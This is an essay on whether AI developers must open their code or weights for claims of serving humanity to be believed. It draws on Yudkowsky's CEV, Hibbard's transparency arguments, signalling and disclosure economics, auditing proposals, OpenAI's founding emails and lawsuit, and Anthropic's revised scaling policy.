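# Whether AI developers must open their work for their stated goals to be believed, and what governments learned from inspecting source code

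## The argument that a developer serving humanity must open its work

Several organisations that build powerful artificial intelligence, or hope to, say that they do so for the good of humanity. A stated goal is what a developer says its AI, or the organisation itself, should achieve and for whom. Outsiders can rarely check such a statement, and a group with worse intentions would have good reason to make the same one. Since at least 2008, some researchers and critics have argued that a developer who claims to serve everyone must therefore open its work to everyone. Governments face a similar but smaller problem when they buy software from a company they don't fully trust. They want to know whether the software does anything the company has not mentioned, and some have read the company's source code to find out.

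### What a developer can open

Programmers write software as source code, text in a programming language that other programmers can read, criticise and change. Before most programs run, a tool translates the source code into a binary, the machine-readable version that people install. Anyone with the binary can run the program, but working out from it what the programmers wrote is slow and takes specialised skill.

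A present-day AI model has weights as well as source code. The code mainly sets out how the system learns and calculates. The model's behavior depends on the weights, which are numbers that the developer's software adjusted repeatedly during training to fit a large body of data. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and people cannot simply read a purpose from them as they might from a line of code.

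A developer who releases source code under an open source licence lets anyone read, run, change and share it. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for download, often without the training data or the training code. Controlled inspection is much narrower, because only chosen inspectors may read the work, under set conditions, and they may not copy it or run it elsewhere. Transparency is the general word for outsiders' ability to learn what a system is for, how it works and how its developer made it, and a developer could provide much of that without publishing any code.

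The people who first had this argument mostly pictured an AI whose goals a programmer would write down, so they had reason to expect more from "open source" than someone looking at a file of weights does.

### A plan to act on everyone's wishes

Much of the early dispute concerned one small charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) described what he thought an AI far more intelligent than people should do first. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but in a clear sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls that his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew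 more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, which could give way to a quite different arrangement if humanity's extrapolated wishes favored one.

A plan like this is unusually hard to check from outside. Normally, when someone claims to act on another person's behalf, that person can object. Yudkowsky endorsed this check for dealings between humans, and didn't think anyone should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. CEV is deliberately designed without this check, because it would follow wishes that people might hold after years of learning and might not recognise today. A protest would therefore prove little. Yudkowsky also guessed that a working CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, so the system wouldn't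 explain itself either.

Yudkowsky also left the programmers some latitude. He called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but he granted that they choose where the process starts: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." If their first definition of humanity's wishes gave an unacceptable result, he would allow them about three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three), and he warned against going through sixteen. Before the final launch they could switch the AI off but not steer it. They might also appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. These are serious precautions, but the project itself would control all of them, and outsiders would have only its word that it had stopped at three tries.

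In 2010 supporters and critics of the Institute argued about this on the web forum LessWrong. One commenter wanted the Institute to submit to public examination, especially because it asked for money, and complained that it had produced only two papers on CEV in six years. A defender answered that the Institute was tiny and the problem huge, so people should expect limited results so early. Another participant had received private assurances that the Institute would go to great lengths not to do anything nasty. This person believed the assurances and doubted that anyone could hope for better from any group in the field.

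The critic replied that programmers traditionally show they won't keep the results of a joint effort for themselves by releasing the source code under a permissive licence, which lets others reuse it with few conditions. The critic thought private assurances were worth almost nothing by comparison.

The retort is a good one, but the tradition behind it addresses a narrower worry than the one about CEV. Contributors to a shared program fear that whoever runs the project will take their joint work private. An open licence removes that fear, since everybody keeps a copy. With an AI that might reshape the world, people mostly want to know what the person running the project will do with their own copy, which the licence doesn't settle.

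### Hibbard and the designers as agents

Two years before that thread, Bill Hibbard (2008) had reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Open Source AI*. Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote the paper for a workshop attached to AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability). The organisers wanted to discuss AGI's social and ethical implications in light of the technical state of the field.

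Hibbard begins with the division of labour, in which experts act as agents for other people, as when officials make laws for citizens and executives run companies for the owners. Any agent may become corrupt and serve himself at the expense of those he represents. Hibbard considers transparency an essential tool against corruption because it lets the people represented see the agent's decisions and circumstances. He then argues that the designers of superhuman AI, and the managers who control the money and machines for it, represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", since the results will affect everyone profoundly. Neither law nor public opinion recognised them as agents. Hibbard wanted both to change, and he thought that transparency, including an open source design, would have to follow.

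Hibbard expects even designers who start out honest and accept that they represent humanity to face intense temptation, so openness in his version serves more to keep checking on them over time than to detect lies. He returned to the idea eight years later, after an essay against open AI had contrasted a "Dr. Evil" and a "Dr. Amoral" with a "Dr. Good". In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) asked how anyone knows that Dr. Good really is good. He wanted public opinion to pressure every Dr. Good to actually be good, and was happy for them to have glory and riches in return.

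Hibbard also argued in the 2008 paper that other people should examine an AI's design whether or not anyone can prove mathematically that the AI will stay friendly to humans as it changes. Yudkowsky hoped for such a proof. The AI researcher Shane Legg had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had replied that he only needed to prove something about its intentions. Hibbard thought the reply failed, because intentions have to take effect in the physical world too. If no proof is possible, he argued, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to search the design for flaws. If a proof is possible, it may still contain errors, and somebody must confirm that the actual design meets the proof's conditions.

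He also thought that openness would make the politics of AI more cooperative, by reassuring the public that they and the experts they trust have a part in the decision. Here the Singularity Institute puzzled him. Its long-time leader had expressed contempt for politics and yet held that AI must obey strict constraints, which presumably only governments could enforce. Did the Institute mean to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react? Hibbard added, in fairness, that Ben Goertzel had become the Institute's director of research in 2007 and that the Institute was sponsoring an open source AI project, OpenCog. (An organisation can evidently open one project and leave outsiders guessing about its main plan.)

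His evidence from practice is slight, and he calls it anecdotal. He released a 3-D visualisation program, Vis5D, as open source in 1989, and the generosity of the people who gathered around it surprised him. That is some reason to expect open projects to attract pleasant collaborators, but it is little evidence of how people would behave when they could gain control of a superhuman machine.

Hibbard argued for democratic control of AI in a 2002 book and, as he recalls in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, had pressed ever since for transparency about "the purpose and means" of all advanced systems. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) refused to sign the principles, 23 guidelines that came out of a conference of AI researchers. Two of the guidelines call for transparency, one about the reasons when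 an AI causes harm and the other about judicial decisions made with AI, but he found both much too narrow. Others ask that AI conform to human values. But people's interests conflict and they disagree about values, so somebody has to decide what these guidelines mean in practice, and without transparency the public must trust "technology elites" to decide reasonably. CEV raises the same difficulty in an extreme form.

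### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. The group claims that its AI will serve everyone.
2. An insincere group would claim the same.
3. So the claim alone should not raise anyone's confidence in the group.
4. The stakes entitle outsiders to more than a claim.
5. Only open work lets outsiders check.
6. Therefore the group must open its work.

A group's charter, essays and appeals for donations will usually show whether it claims to serve everyone, but the wording needs a close reading. Yudkowsky's idea of serving everyone, for example, did not include a guarantee for minorities. He allowed that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out to have selfish extrapolated wishes, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and he thought it dangerous to rig the starting point to prevent that.

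The claim about insincere groups is empirical as well. One of the 2010 critics simply observed that anyone who wanted to shape the future to their own liking would also write benevolent articles. Better evidence would come from cases in which an organisation's internal records or products later contradicted its public account of itself. Hibbard's favourite example is Volkswagen's emissions software. Self-interested developers who openly say they work for their shareholders would be evidence against the claim. If many do, then a developer's statement that it serves humanity is at least weak evidence of sincerity. The statement carries no information only if sincere and insincere groups make it equally often.

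One can estimate how many people a system would affect and how badly it might go, and look at what societies demand of trustees, officials and others who hold power over strangers, but no measurement will settle what the stakes entitle outsiders to. Hibbard's comparison with agents is weak in one respect, because citizens elect officials and nobody appointed the Singularity Institute. Still, a group that proposes to act on humanity's behalf without asking can hardly claim to owe humanity less because nobody appointed it. The defender's complaint about disproportion is stronger. In 2010 the Institute had a very incomplete theory and no finished AI whose code it could have published. Outsiders' entitlement to inspect a project probably grows as the project approaches a working system.

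The argument depends mostly on the claim that open source is the only remedy, which some people who shared Hibbard's worry denied. One opponent of openness in the 2010 thread feared that whoever was hastiest would launch a published AI, and preferred that trustworthy people study the code in a controlled setting and take nothing away with them. The same disagreement arose after Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, launched a petition for transparency about "what AI is used for and how it works". Replying to Hibbard (2016), in *Getting the word out about the petition*, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna agreed that both kinds of knowledge were very important, but thought it a mistake to bundle them with open source, which she considered dangerous for advanced AI. If she is right that transparency doesn't require open source, the argument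 supports a duty to be transparent but not a duty to publish the code. The relevant evidence would be a record of what chosen inspectors could see, what they found, and whether anyone outside had reason to believe them. Governments that read software vendors' source code have the longest such record.

Open code might also be too little, because a group can publish one program and run another. To play down the danger of publishing algorithms, Hibbard cites Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, who said that rivals find it hard to match a company's data, not its algorithms. But if the data make the difference, someone who has read only the algorithm has missed a large part of what determines the system's behaviour.

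Even if every premise is granted, the conclusion follows only if publishing the work does less harm than leaving the claim unchecked. Krakovna and the opponents in the thread rejected that further premise.

### Sincerity, mistakes and power

People who call for openness want different things from it. Some want proof that the developers are sincere. Some want outsiders to catch the developers' honest mistakes. Others want a share of the power, meaning the right to copy the work and run it themselves. A project can provide any one of these without the others.

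Holden Karnofsky accepted the Singularity Institute's good motives without reading any code, but this did not reduce his fear that it would make a disastrous error. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he assessed the Institute for the charity evaluator GiveWell, which he co-directed, and based his published criticism only on information that the Institute had made public. He credited many of its people with a "sincere wish" to help the world, but advised against giving it money. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if the Institute built what it believed was a friendly AI and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check its argument for the AI's safety, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His complaint about transparency concerned a theft. The Institute had lost $118,803 in 2009,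 against a budget of $541,080 for the year, and he had found no satisfactory public explanation from it.

Sincerity may also be less reassuring than it seems. When the critic in the 2010 thread remarked that a self-serving group would write benevolent papers, another commenter added that the group might come to believe them. The commenter quoted the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton, who thought that people who preach altruism for selfish ends are more convincing when they hide the motive even from themselves. An inspector who looks for a lie will find none in such people. Yudkowsky had made a similar point with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who build a superintelligence and are "nice people, by their lights". In either case, an inspector might catch a design that favours its makers, but would have to study the work to do so, because the makers' character and beliefs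 about themselves will not reveal it.

Hibbard's remark about proofs illustrates how a developer could let outsiders find mistakes without the other effects of openness. A group could publish a mathematical proof that its design stays friendly and keep all its code secret. Mathematicians anywhere could then find any faulty step, but they would not learn whether the group intended to build the design it described, and they would have no program to run.

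A developer who releases a model's weights without training data or an explanation does roughly the reverse. Anyone with adequate hardware can run and alter the model from the first day. Some may happen to find its faults, but they all have a share of power whether or not anyone does, and they learn almost nothing about why the developer made the model as it is.

In the 2010 thread, the defenders of open source cared a great deal about this share of power. They pointed to LibreOffice, an office suite whose developers had just copied the code of OpenOffice to continue it separately, because they feared what its new owner, Oracle, would do to users. The right to leave made Oracle's intentions matter less, so nobody had to establish them. An opponent replied that leaving helps people who need good software but does not protect them from somebody else's harmful AI. The opponent also thought that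 open source makers behave better mainly because abusive firms never open their code. If that were true, an open licence would be a fair sign of good character but would do little to prevent harm. The defenders answered that people with capable software of their own are at least better placed to resist.

Hibbard expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a small number of institutions possess. If so, most people could not run the program even if an open licence allowed them to.

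## What a stated goal tells an outsider

Whether a developer's promise to serve humanity should change anyone's mind depends on who else would make the same promise. Economists have studied similar problems since the early 1970s, mostly involving job applicants, sellers and company managers. One side knows something the other doesn't and may have reason to mislead, but the other side has to act anyway. The informed side can try to convince the other by talking, doing something expensive, or producing evidence. Each can work, but under quite different conditions.

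### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is talk that the listener cannot check. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines it as plain conversation that binds nobody and has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. It can still be useful. Someone who phones a friend to say which entrance she is waiting at has no reason to lie, so the friend should believe her. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a lecture on game theory, gives the two extreme cases. If speaker and listener always want the same thing, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which neither can gain by being the only one to change) where the speaker reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the talk is worth no more than random babble.

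*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what a speaker reveals when the speaker's and listener's interests only partly align. The speaker divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in. Suppose a project's safety score lies between 0 and 100, every score is equally likely, and only the developer knows it. Outsiders want to treat the project exactly as its score warrants, while the developer wants them to treat it as 10 points safer. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the score it wants outsiders to act on and the score they do act on. Exact reporting fails because a developer with a score of 50 would report 60, and outsiders would stop believing the figures.

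The developer can credibly send at most two messages, "below 30" and "above 30". Outsiders who hear the first act as if the project's score were 15, and those who hear the second act as if it were 65. A developer whose score is exactly 30 would like them to act as if it were 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it gains nothing by switching messages. If the developer's bias grows from 10 points to 25, outsiders can ignore whatever it tells them.

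The developer in that example at least wants outsiders to respond to the truth, give or take ten points. A developer with bad intentions wants outsiders' confidence whatever the truth is, and one with good intentions usually does too, since both need money, staff and permission. If one wording won more confidence than another, both would adopt it.

Developers who make identical statements can behave very differently. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House announced in 2023. The best company scored 83.3 per cent and the worst 13.3 per cent. Some of the gap may be because certain commitments didn't suit some companies' businesses well. Companies that signed early tended to score higher.

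Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that the people who write a company's ethics principles may report their own intentions honestly. The principles can still be useless for predicting what the company will do if nothing ties its later conduct to those intentions.

### Costly signals

An act can convince an outsider where talk fails if the act is harder for the insincere than for the sincere. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows this with employers who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In its simplest example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive one is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker a half. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

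If "enough" means 1.5 units, the less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so doesn't study. The more productive worker spends 0.75 for the same gain, so does. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates them, while a lower one leads everyone to study and a higher one leads no one to. The education need not teach anything. In the standard version, from which *Signaling to Experts* starts, it is pure waste, and employers learn from it only because it costs the two workers different amounts.

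A company with bad plans and a large budget can pay for a safety conference as easily as a company with good ones, so an expensive gesture is not automatically a signal of sincerity. Openness meets Spence's condition for a signal only if the trust it earns is worth more than a sincere group loses by publishing and less than an insincere group loses. If the code contains a hidden function that favours its makers, publication risks exposing them, and an insincere group could lose far more than a sincere one. But if the group plans to use an ordinary, well-made system for its own ends, publishing the code exposes nothing. This group may even lose less than a sincere one, which also worries about what strangers will do with the code. Spence's condition then fails, and groups that care little about the consequences could be the most willing to publish.

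CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signal" a little differently, for a statement or act whose sender would lose political support, reputation or money by failing to honour it. Its brief on AI distinguishes such signals partly by when the loss or expense occurs. A developer that publicly commits to testing its models loses something only if it backs down, whereas one that builds a testing facility spends money at the start. Continuing verification requires repeated spending, and research into more interpretable models can earn back some of what it cost. A sceptic would probably find the public commitment the least convincing of these, because a developer loses nothing by breaking a promise if nobody can see the breach.

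Rosenstock treats a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as two views of the same thing. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator jumps high into the air, which a slow gazelle cannot do convincingly. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have the same colours and get the same protection. An outsider would like developers to signal their goals in a way that is harder to fake, like the gazelle's jump.

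### Verifiable disclosure

In verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this kind of disclosure in 1981, Grossman with sellers who know the quality of their goods. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places it at one end of a continuum, with cheap talk, where the speaker can lie freely, at the other. The listener must be able to check the evidence or have good reason to trust someone else's check.

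A mission statement is cheap talk unless a law or contract lets somebody enforce it. Releasing code under an open licence is both verifiable disclosure, because outsiders can check what the code contains, and a costly signal, to the extent that an insincere group would lose more by publishing. An inspection report is harder to classify. The inspectors have seen evidence, but everyone else has only their word, so the report's value depends on what the inspectors would lose by misreporting and on whether the developer could have suppressed bad news. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

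### How far openness should move an outsider

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies. For a group that opens its work, it reads:

P(sincere | open) = P(open | sincere) × P(sincere) / P(open)

An outsider who is 60 per cent confident that a group is sincere would expect 60 out of 100 such groups to be sincere. (These figures are invented.) If all 100 publish the same mission statement, it doesn't help the outsider tell which groups are sincere, so the outsider's confidence stays at 60 per cent.

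Suppose that 60 of 100 groups are sincere, and that 80 per cent of the sincere groups and 10 per cent of the insincere ones open their work. Then 48 sincere groups and 4 insincere ones open, so an outsider's confidence that an open group is sincere should rise from 60 to 92 per cent. Of the closed groups, 12 are sincere and 36 are not, so confidence in a closed group should fall to 25 per cent.

An outsider learns less from secrecy if sincere groups believe that publication is dangerous. If they open only 20 per cent of the time, while insincere groups still open 10 per cent of the time, 12 of the 60 sincere groups and 4 of the 40 insincere ones open, so an open group has a 75 per cent chance of being sincere. Of the closed groups, 48 are sincere and 36 are insincere, so a closed group has a 57 per cent chance, close to the 60 per cent the outsider started with.

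Most of the dispute about openness could therefore come from different estimates of one number, the share of sincere groups that would stay closed. Someone who thinks publishing AI is harmless will treat secrecy as strong evidence of insincerity, while someone who thinks publishing is reckless will treat secrecy as little evidence, and both may be applying Bayes' rule correctly.

The share of insincere groups that open their work matters too, and it will change once outsiders reward openness. If insincere groups learn to publish 60 per cent of the time, while sincere ones publish 80 per cent, confidence that an open group is sincere drops from 92 to 67 per cent. Rosenstock connects this kind of erosion with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

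### Why silence should count against a developer

Grossman and Milgrom's analyses imply a much harsher judgement of silence than the 57 per cent above. In a simple example, a sender knows a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants a receiver to guess as high as possible. The sender can show the number or stay silent, but cannot show a false one.

1. If every sender stayed silent, the receiver would guess the average, 3.
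2. Senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing it, so they do.
3. The receiver now knows that silence means 1, 2 or 3, and guesses 2.
4. Senders with a 3 would rather show it than have the receiver guess 2.
5. Silence now means 1 or 2, and the receiver guesses 1.5, so senders with a 2 show theirs as well.
6. Only senders with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking, and the receiver reads silence as a 1.

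Economists call this unravelling. Applied to AI, it would mean that developers with even moderately reassuring evidence would show it without a law requiring them to, and that outsiders should assume the worst of a developer that shows nothing.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the process stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose showing the number costs the sender 1.2. Senders with a 4 or a 5 still gain by showing it. A sender with a 3 would net only 1.8 by showing it, but gets 2 by staying silent along with the 1s and 2s. The receiver then can't tell a middling sender from a bad one. For an AI developer, disclosure might mean losing trade secrets, exposing weaknesses to attack, or enabling people who copy the work to do harm.

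Ronald Dye reached a similar result in 1985 without any cost, by assuming that outsiders don't know whether the sender has evidence at all. Suppose that half of all senders have no number to show. Senders with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and be mistaken for them. The receiver's best guess after silence is about 2.6, which is more than either could get by speaking. This seems to describe a developer asked to prove what its AI is really trying to do. It may have run no relevant test, or it may have run one and disliked the result.

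Even where unravelling should work, people may judge silence too generously. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play essentially the game above in a laboratory, with secret numbers from 1 to 5. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed higher. If unravelling had been complete, every sender with a number above 1 would have shown it, and every receiver would have guessed 1 when the sender stayed silent.

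Senders disclosed good numbers but withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they weren't shown. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers to interpret silence.

Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough when they lacked repeated feedback. The public is in a similar position, because it seldom gets feedback on a developer's sincerity, and for the most powerful systems it might get it only once. The laboratory players also knew that every sender had a number, so they did not face Dye's difficulty. Outsiders who judge an AI developer face both that difficulty and their own credulity.

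### Whether openness selects or restrains

The two sides in the 2010 thread disagreed about why open projects might treat people better than closed ones. One side thought that abusive groups stay closed, and the other thought that openness restrains developers because users can take the code and leave.

LibreOffice, the defenders' example, is good evidence that people can leave, but it does little to show that the prospect of their leaving had restrained Oracle.

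Projects forced to open would provide better evidence. Suppose 40 per cent of closed projects mistreat their users and only 10 per cent of open ones do, a gap that either selection or discipline could explain. Then a court or a new law forces some closed projects, picked more or less at random, to publish under an open licence. If 40 per cent of them still mistreat users, selection explains the original gap. If the figure falls to 10 per cent, discipline explains it, and if it falls to 25 per cent, each explains half. Projects that open voluntarily are a weaker test because their managers may have changed their attitude to users at the same time.

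Researchers could also compare projects by how easily users can leave. If the threat of users leaving disciplines developers, the effect should be strong where anyone can run the program on a laptop and weak where running it takes a data centre. Selection alone would not produce this pattern, unless abusive groups also noticed the difference and opened mainly the programs that nobody else can run.

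The distinction matters for anyone who wants to make openness compulsory. If selection is the whole explanation, outsiders could no longer use openness to tell the two kinds of group apart, because both would have to open their work. The outsider in the Bayes example would be back at 60 per cent until somebody read the code and found something. If discipline is the explanation, a requirement would improve conduct even among groups that resent it.

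Selective disclosure weakens both mechanisms. A group can publish a minor project and keep its main one closed, or release weights and withhold the training data. An insincere group can do this almost as easily as a sincere one, so both kinds do it at similar rates and outsiders learn little from it. Discipline is weaker because users who leave can take only what they already have. If the group keeps the data, the computing power and the next version, leaving is much less attractive. Rosenstock describes a milder form that hardly anyone calls deceptive, in which a company advertises its product's good result on one metric and leaves out poor results on related ones. Even if every published figure is true, an outsider has to ask which tests the company ran and who chose the ones to publish.

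### Claims that could turn out to be false

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to apply this kind of thinking to AI developers. Several OpenAI employees helped write it, along with researchers from universities, institutes and other companies. The paper observed that developers had widely adopted ethics principles, but that the principles were not binding and outsiders could not easily compare them with what developers did. It argued that people who board an aeroplane rely on the technologies, laws and institutions that make it safe, rather than on the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

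"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends that developers make verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements on which evidence and arguments can bear. It does not require certainty. "We build AI for humanity" does not work as a verifiable claim because almost any conduct is compatible with it. A statement of how much computing power a project used is much better, because an outsider with the right measurements could find out if it was false.

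The ten recommendations by Brundage and colleagues cover institutions, software and hardware. The institutional ones were a task force on independent auditing, exercises in which people try to misuse a system, rewards for finding bias or safety flaws, and more sharing of information about incidents. The software ones were records that let investigators trace how a system came to do what it did, research into how models work internally, and tools that protect privacy. The hardware ones were secure chips, a very detailed measurement of one project's computing power, and public money to give academics the computing power to test industry's claims.

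Much of this programme would turn cheap talk into verifiable disclosure. Some of it also addresses Dye's problem. If a developer must keep records of a given kind, outsiders know that the evidence exists, so the developer can't withhold it and claim to have none.

The programme does not fully address doubts about a developer's sincerity, though. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. A developer could prove every such claim about a system and still intend to use it for its own benefit. Brundage and colleagues also concede that some important claims cannot be verified.

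Miles Brundage later left OpenAI and founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for independent audits of leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, makes a commercial version of the argument. It warns of adverse selection, in which careful developers pay for safety while careless ones make similar claims at lower cost. If buyers can't tell them apart, careful developers get no reward for the extra expense. Audits would show buyers the difference. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

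A stated goal is largely a promise about what the developer will do later, when it may have far more power, but even a perfect audit describes only the present. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that the party making it will follow through. The ability to make such commitments is also dangerous because it can be used for extortion and brinkmanship. For example, a developer that could irrevocably commit to sharing its AI's benefits could also commit to carrying out a threat.

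## Developers' stated goals and what later records showed

Outsiders can occasionally compare a developer's promises with what its leaders were writing to each other at the time. The fullest such record is OpenAI's, mainly because one of its founders sued it. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, rewrote its best-known safety promise in public, so anyone could compare the old and new versions.

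### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money for investors. It also said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. On launch day, Higginbotham (2015) described a firmer commitment in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reporting that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available.

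The launch announcement on OpenAI's website no longer includes the word "safely". It now says the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which copied the press release, ends that phrase with "as is possible safely". So does MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), which took the wording from OpenAI's website the day after the launch. The omission is probably not an attempt to mislead, because the missing word would help OpenAI's later defence. It is still awkward that people need someone else's copy to check exactly what a developer promised.

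On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's research head Ilya Sutskever emailed his co-founder Elon Musk about *Should AI Be Open?*, the essay with the Dr. Good that Hibbard later questioned. The exchange is on Internal Tech Emails, a site that republishes technology executives' correspondence. The essay describes the danger of a hard takeoff, in which an AI becomes vastly more capable too quickly for anyone to respond. In Sutskever's summary, if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI.

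He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI first said publicly in its Charter of April 2018 that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its research it published, though it still published most of it at the time. By 2023 it was withholding the size, training data and training method of its GPT-4 model, citing both safety and competition. It also changed its legal form. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, and in 2025 it converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which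 may seek profit but must also weigh a stated public purpose.

### What the lawsuit brought out

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), his complaint alleged that the company had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft while still promising to benefit all of humanity.

OpenAI responded by publishing some of the founders' emails, including Sutskever's. In the accompanying post, OpenAI argued that Musk had understood all along that the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI. It said it had created the for-profit arm because building AGI turned out to cost far more than the founders had imagined. As evidence that its products benefit the public, it cited examples such as Iceland's use of GPT-4 to help preserve the Icelandic language. In the main text, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's line about not sharing the science but left out the words about recruitment that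 immediately followed. VentureBeat printed those words too, using the emails OpenAI had posted.

Many more emails came out through the court case, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them with those OpenAI chose to release. Some date from a 2017 dispute over who would control the organisation. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, warning Musk against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. Presumably all these men could read OpenAI's code whenever they liked, but they couldn't use it to judge what one of them would do with control of the organisation.

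The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, the removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He said he had grasped the extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner.

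On 18 May a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. Musk's claims were in time only if the harm occurred after cut-off dates in 2021 and 2022, listed in IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

Anyone who thinks the promise was insincere can point to the remark about recruitment. OpenAI was attracting staff and goodwill with an openness that Sutskever, its research head, already expected to reduce. OpenAI's defenders can answer that it closed up because the risks grew, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Sutskever was planning for the change three weeks after the launch, long before OpenAI had a model worth hiding. The emails better fit an account between these two. The founders may well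 have wanted everyone to benefit while regarding openness as a temporary means to that end, and they were slow to tell the public that it was temporary.

The emails do not show whether the company later put profit ahead of its mission, because secrecy both protects a commercial lead and keeps dangerous methods away from careless people. A company that cared only about its lead would act much like one that cared only about safety.

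In 2016, OpenAI was publishing its work while Sutskever was explaining in private correspondence why it should become less open. Open source code would not have revealed this plan, and an outsider who judged OpenAI by its openness would have been most confident in it at that time. The correspondence became public only after a wealthy co-founder with a competing company went to court.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

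Anthropic made a more specific promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels based on what a model could do, such as help someone create a biological weapon. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would pause. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

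Anthropic removed this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The remaining promises to delay concern models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. It has not promised to wait in the likelier case of a close race with at least one careless competitor.

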